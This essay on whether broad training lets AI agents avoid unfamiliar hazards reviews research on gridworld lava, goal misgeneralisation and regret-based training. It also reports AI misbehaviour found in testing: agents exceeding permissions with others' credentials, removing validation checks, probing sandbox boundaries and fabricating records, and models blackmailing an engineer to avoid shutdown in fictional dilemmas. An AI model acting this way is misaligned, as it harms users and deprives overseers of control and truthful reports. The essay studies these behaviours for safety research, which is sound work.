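Broad enough training could leave few harmful states wholly unfamiliar, so the agent would seldom need pessimism or a mentor. If Alice had trained her robot on a thousand landscapes, some of them volcanic, it would have had plenty of data from which to learn that lava has a low value. A controller built on a language model might not even need to train on volcanic landscapes, because the model's training text would have described lava.

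The number of accidents depends on the share of tasks that contain an unfamiliar hazard, *f*, and on the chance that the agent does harm when it meets one, *h*. If *f* is 1% and *h* is 20%, a million tasks lead to 2,000 accidents. If broader training cuts *f* to 0.01%, they lead to 20. Few dispute that broader training can lower *f*, but they disagree about whether it lowers *h*, which falls only if learning to avoid many dangers also makes an agent better at avoiding new ones. If *h* stays at 20%, 100 million tasks would still lead to 2,000 accidents.

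What the training varies also matters. Suppose a situation has ten features, each with two forms, which makes 1,024 combinations. If one feature always takes the same form in training, the agent can encounter only 512 of them, and more runs won't expose it to the rest.

### New layouts with familiar lava

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, studied an easier problem than Alice's, because their agents had encountered lava in training and only the layouts were new. Each world was a 5-by-5 grid with walls, one lava cell and one goal. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for entering the lava and 0 for running out of time after 50 steps. In the harder version, the agent saw only the cells around it and uncovered the map as it moved. The researchers counted a timeout as an acceptable failure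 and entering the lava as a catastrophe.

Researchers trained DQN agents on a fixed set of layouts until performance stopped improving, then tested them on new layouts with no further learning. Agents that were perfect in training still entered the lava in the tests, even after training on 1,000 layouts. A 5-by-5 grid has 13,800 ways to place three objects, so 1,000 layouts cover only a small fraction of them. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues had found that agents could generalise perfectly in similar gridworlds after training on 10,000 environments. The Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning Group, which published a summary of the work, notes that more varied training usually helps, but that simulations are expensive and a wider range of them needs a bigger model.

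Two additions reduced catastrophes, even with few training layouts. The first was an ensemble, in which the agent averaged the Q-values of nine networks. In one test state, a single network's Q-value was highest for a move into the lava, but the average was highest for a safe move. The second was a *blocker*, a classifier trained on the agent's record of which actions had led to lava. If the blocker rated the chosen action as probably catastrophic, the agent tried its next-best action, and the run ended if no action passed. With more than 100 training layouts, agents with a blocker solved fewer new layouts than ordinary DQN. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the blocker was too cautious and stopped some runs that would have succeeded.

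Ensembles helped much less in CoinRun, the game in which a character runs and jumps towards a coin. The researchers removed every obstacle except lava and trained five agents on each of four sets of levels, which contained 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels. Combining the five agents, by majority vote or by averaging their action preferences, slightly reduced the rate of catastrophes with 10 training levels and hardly changed it with more.

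In the gridworld, the fatal action comes one step before the lava. In CoinRun, a jump can take about five steps to land, and the character can't change course in mid-air, so a blocker that recognises danger only one step ahead would act too late. The Oxford group also suspects that combining agents makes behaviour incoherent over time. For example, if one agent would jump early and another late, switching between them by vote could make the character start a run-up and then miss the jump.

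The researchers then asked whether the ensemble could at least predict a fall, so that a person could intervene. They computed a warning score

U = α · μ + β · σ

where μ is the average of the five agents' value estimates, σ is their spread, and α and β are adjustable weights. For agents trained on 10 levels, using the spread improved predictions of a fall on the next step. It helped less when the agents had trained on more levels or when the warning had to cover the next ten steps. The score therefore worked best when the character was already falling and nobody could save it.

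False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose that 1% of steps come shortly before a fall, and that an alarm sounds on 80% of those steps and on 10% of the rest. The alarm will then give about 12 false alarms for every correct one.

### Competent agents with the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can keep its skills in a new environment but use them for something other than the reward it trained on. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*. Their main example was the misplaced coin in CoinRun, which Trinh and colleagues later used to test requests for help. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, where the coin had always been in training.

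Training on more levels of the same kind doesn't correct this. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels that varied in many ways but always had the coin at the end. When the coin was moved, the agent got it 59.13% of the time. A baseline agent got it 55.50% of the time, and the difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

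Langosco and colleagues examined the agent's value network on 950 images. It gave high values to the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Every level in training had ended with a coin, so even very extensive training didn't teach the network to give an empty level end a lower value. The policy didn't follow these values closely. The network gave its highest values to positions just before the end wall, but when the researchers made it possible to pass through the wall, the agent did so in all 114 cases. A designer who had inspected only the value network would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

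When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, agents were much more likely to go for it in the tests. A policy that ignores the coin would lose little reward on such a training set. If it missed 45% of the misplaced coins, each worth 10 points, it would lose an average of 0.09 points per level, yet that was enough to change what the agents learned. Shah and colleagues replicated the original failure and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere in the level.

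Broader training doesn't always remove the problem so easily. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in a maze, placing the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner. The mouse continued to rely on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, they trained agents to reach a yellow line, which didn't show whether colour or shape mattered. When the agents then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, they chose the gem 89% of the time.

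### Searching for the situations that matter

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain when situations are too rare in training to correct a wrong goal. A level is *distinguishing* here if an agent pursuing the wrong goal in it can lose much of the intended reward. If a share α of training levels are distinguishing, and total reward per level is scaled to between 0 and 1, an agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most α on average. Training that stops once a policy is within ε of the best possible average reward may therefore stop at this agent if α is no larger than ε.

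For example, suppose training stops within 0.01 of the best average, and one level in 1,000 is distinguishing. Pursuing the wrong goal loses at most 0.001 on average, so the agent passes. If 90% of levels in deployment are distinguishing and the agent loses more than 0.5 on each, its average loss is more than 0.45. The theorem shows only that this can happen, because it doesn't model which policies training tends to find.

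The researchers propose training on the levels where the agent has the most regret, meaning its reward falls furthest short of the best possible. If the mouse ignores the cheese, an adversary that chooses levels for high regret will keep moving the cheese away from the corner. An adversary that looked only for low reward might choose unsolvable mazes, which have zero regret and teach the mouse nothing.

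Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best average reward, for any mixture of levels the adversary could have chosen. The main result assumes the agent can observe which level it is in. In their grid-world experiments, agents trained on random levels pursued the wrong goal. Agents trained with existing regret-based methods were more resistant but sometimes failed too.

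The proof requires a level generator that can produce the distinguishing levels, and a reward that is correct in them. If the generator can't produce lava, the adversary can't choose levels that contain it. If Alice added lava to the generator but left it out of her reward function, driving into it wouldn't increase her robot's regret. Regret-based training is good at finding rare combinations of things that designers have already modelled, but it doesn't add the things they left out.

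Pretraining on pictures or text might remove the problem. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) tested driving agents assisted by a pretrained vision-language model, which relates images to text descriptions. On new maps with light traffic, the assisted agents had a catastrophe in 35% of runs and the unassisted agents in 30%. In a racing simulator, the rates were 8% and 2%, but the difference was within the margin of error, and the unassisted agents hardly moved forward on the new tracks. The most encouraging result came from merging traffic, where a danger was visible several steps ahead. In light traffic, the front camera rarely showed a collision coming early enough for the model's knowledge of what a crash looks like to help.

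Researchers also use "unseen" for very different degrees of novelty. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested running robots at target speeds absent from training but within the trained range. It treats these tests as easier than its navigation tests, which arranged goals and obstacles differently from training. In the harder tests, agents pretrained with varied limits on future cost could adapt their behaviour to a given limit.

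*Broadening the training set for alignment*, an online essay, makes a similar distinction using the example of a network that recognises forks. A new fork of a familiar design is only slightly outside the training data. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is much further outside it. The essay argues that most evaluations are like the first case, while expecting a chatbot's training to carry over to running the world is like expecting the network to recognise the second fork.

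### What carries over to language-model agents

A language-model agent works through tools, for example by running commands and editing files. Developers first train the model to predict text, then usually train it on examples of good behaviour and by reinforcement learning, with rewards for completing tasks. The agent's state is roughly the text it is working from, including its instructions, its earlier steps and the tools' output. On a long task, that text will almost never match anything in training word for word, so nearly every state is unseen in the strict sense. The differences matter only if they affect what the agent should do.

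Many of these agents have no explicit value function at deployment. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token and selects one, without comparing estimates of future reward. Some training methods use a value network and discard it after training, while others compare several attempts at the same task. These agents therefore don't directly fit the description of an agent that compares its options and picks the one it overestimates most, and a designer can't subtract a penalty from a value that the agent never computes.

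The lack of evidence about unseen states does carry over. Suppose an agent practises coding tasks on disposable copies of a computer, where deleting a folder often clears an error. Each copy resets after the run, so deletion never does lasting harm. On a customer's computer, the same habit could destroy the only copy of their data. Unlike Alice's robot, this agent was trained on text about people losing files, so it could look for a backup first. But its training has rewarded it for deleting folders, possibly without ever rewarding it for checking first.

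Developers now search for such failures. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tests in realistic workplace settings that check whether an agent will do something destructive, leak private data or exceed its permissions. The company also uses auditing agents, which alter tasks and environments to provoke misbehaviour. These agents have found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed validation checks that blocked progress, tried to cross a sandbox boundary to recover lost data, and fabricated replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI doesn't say how often any of this happened, and auditors searching for failures would find more of them than ordinary use would.

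Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have carried out "cyber exploits directed at real people and systems".

Few of these cases resemble the lava example. A model that fabricates records when it can explain why nobody should isn't facing an unknown danger, and neither is an agent that bypasses an explicit refusal of access. Removing a validation check is harder to classify, since the agent may not have understood what the check protected. The study that told models they could quit tested a different problem, in which the user had left out information the agent needed. Broader experience could help with misunderstood checks and missing information, but an agent that ignores a prohibition it can state already knows the action is forbidden.

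Test results may also differ from behaviour in production. OpenAI reports that models which often reason about being tested obeyed warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in production, so the tests are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often harm will occur.

### Alignment training that transferred

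*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed measurements of whether good behaviour carries over to a different kind of situation. The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which an agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. In one, an engineer is about to shut the agent down, and the agent has read emails that reveal the engineer's affair.

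Models that chose blackmail often noted in their reasoning that it could count as blackmail, so the prohibition was familiar to them. But the setting was unfamiliar, because nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of conversations without tools. The researchers think the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about badly behaved AI. Consistent with this, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

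The researchers then trained Claude Sonnet 4 further in different ways. The table shows how often it misbehaved, averaged over the three kinds of dilemma.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, where the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, where the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
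| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data looked least like the test, because a person faced the dilemma and the AI only talked about it. Training on this data matched the best result with about a twenty-eighth as much data, and the model had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on a broader automated assessment. Much of the effect came from the quality of the answers. When the researchers skipped having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's *constitution*, its statement of how Claude should behave and why, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

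Training a model on cases like the test can make it look safer than it is, so a low rate of misbehaviour after such training is weak evidence of safety. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this training, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have it.

In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. More varied training data also helped, but less. When the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to conversations about harmful requests, scores on the dilemmas improved somewhat faster, even though the tools were useless for the task.

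*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values if they are first trained on different documents about their intended behaviour. The examples of good behaviour alone did not determine what the models learned from them, which suggests why the results depend so much on the data.

Removing bad examples can also fail. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied models trained on another model's answers. For some small sets of prompts, dropping the prompts didn't stop the new model from blackmailing in a contrived test, but having a different model write the answers did. Adding more data of this kind could therefore spread a fault to situations that none of the examples seem to cover.

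In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This general judgement appears in a statement of research priorities and gives no rate, but it comes from a team that investigates such failures at the company where Kutasov and colleagues work. It is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who saw some training transfer well and some barely work even on similar cases. They warn that a score of zero on their tests doesn't guarantee safety elsewhere, and they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack in training environments that encourage it.

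### An experiment on unfamiliar hazards

To settle the dispute about *h*, researchers would need to test agents on kinds of hazard absent from training, because an agent that faces only a new layout already knows the hazard. They could build 200 kinds, train separate agents on 10, 50 and 150 of them for the same number of steps, and test every agent on the 50 kinds that none had trained on. If harm fell towards zero as the number of training hazards grew, broad training would be teaching agents to handle dangers they had never met. If harm levelled off at 5%, further variety would mainly reduce how often agents met something new. The researchers would have to report completed tasks alongside accidents, because an agent can avoid crashing by standing still.

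To measure the effect of pretraining on text about the hazards, researchers could repeat the experiment with agents built on two language models, one of them pretrained on text that never mentions the held-out hazards. They could also ask each model, in a separate conversation, whether the harmful action would be acceptable. Suppose an agent destroys data in 80 of 1,000 tasks, and in 60 of those cases the model answers separately that this would be wrong. At most 20 of the failures could then come from a lack of knowledge that the action was wrong, and teaching the model more about data loss would be the wrong remedy for the other 60.

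Investigators could estimate *f* with the Good–Turing method, which is standard in statistics. To estimate the chance that the next case is of a new kind, it divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of cases. If a log of a million tasks contains 200 kinds of hazard that each occurred once, about 0.02% of further tasks should bring a kind that isn't in the log. With *h* at 5%, that would mean about ten accidents per million tasks. The estimate holds only while new tasks resemble the logged ones, so investigators would have to redo it whenever a company gave its agents a different kind of work.
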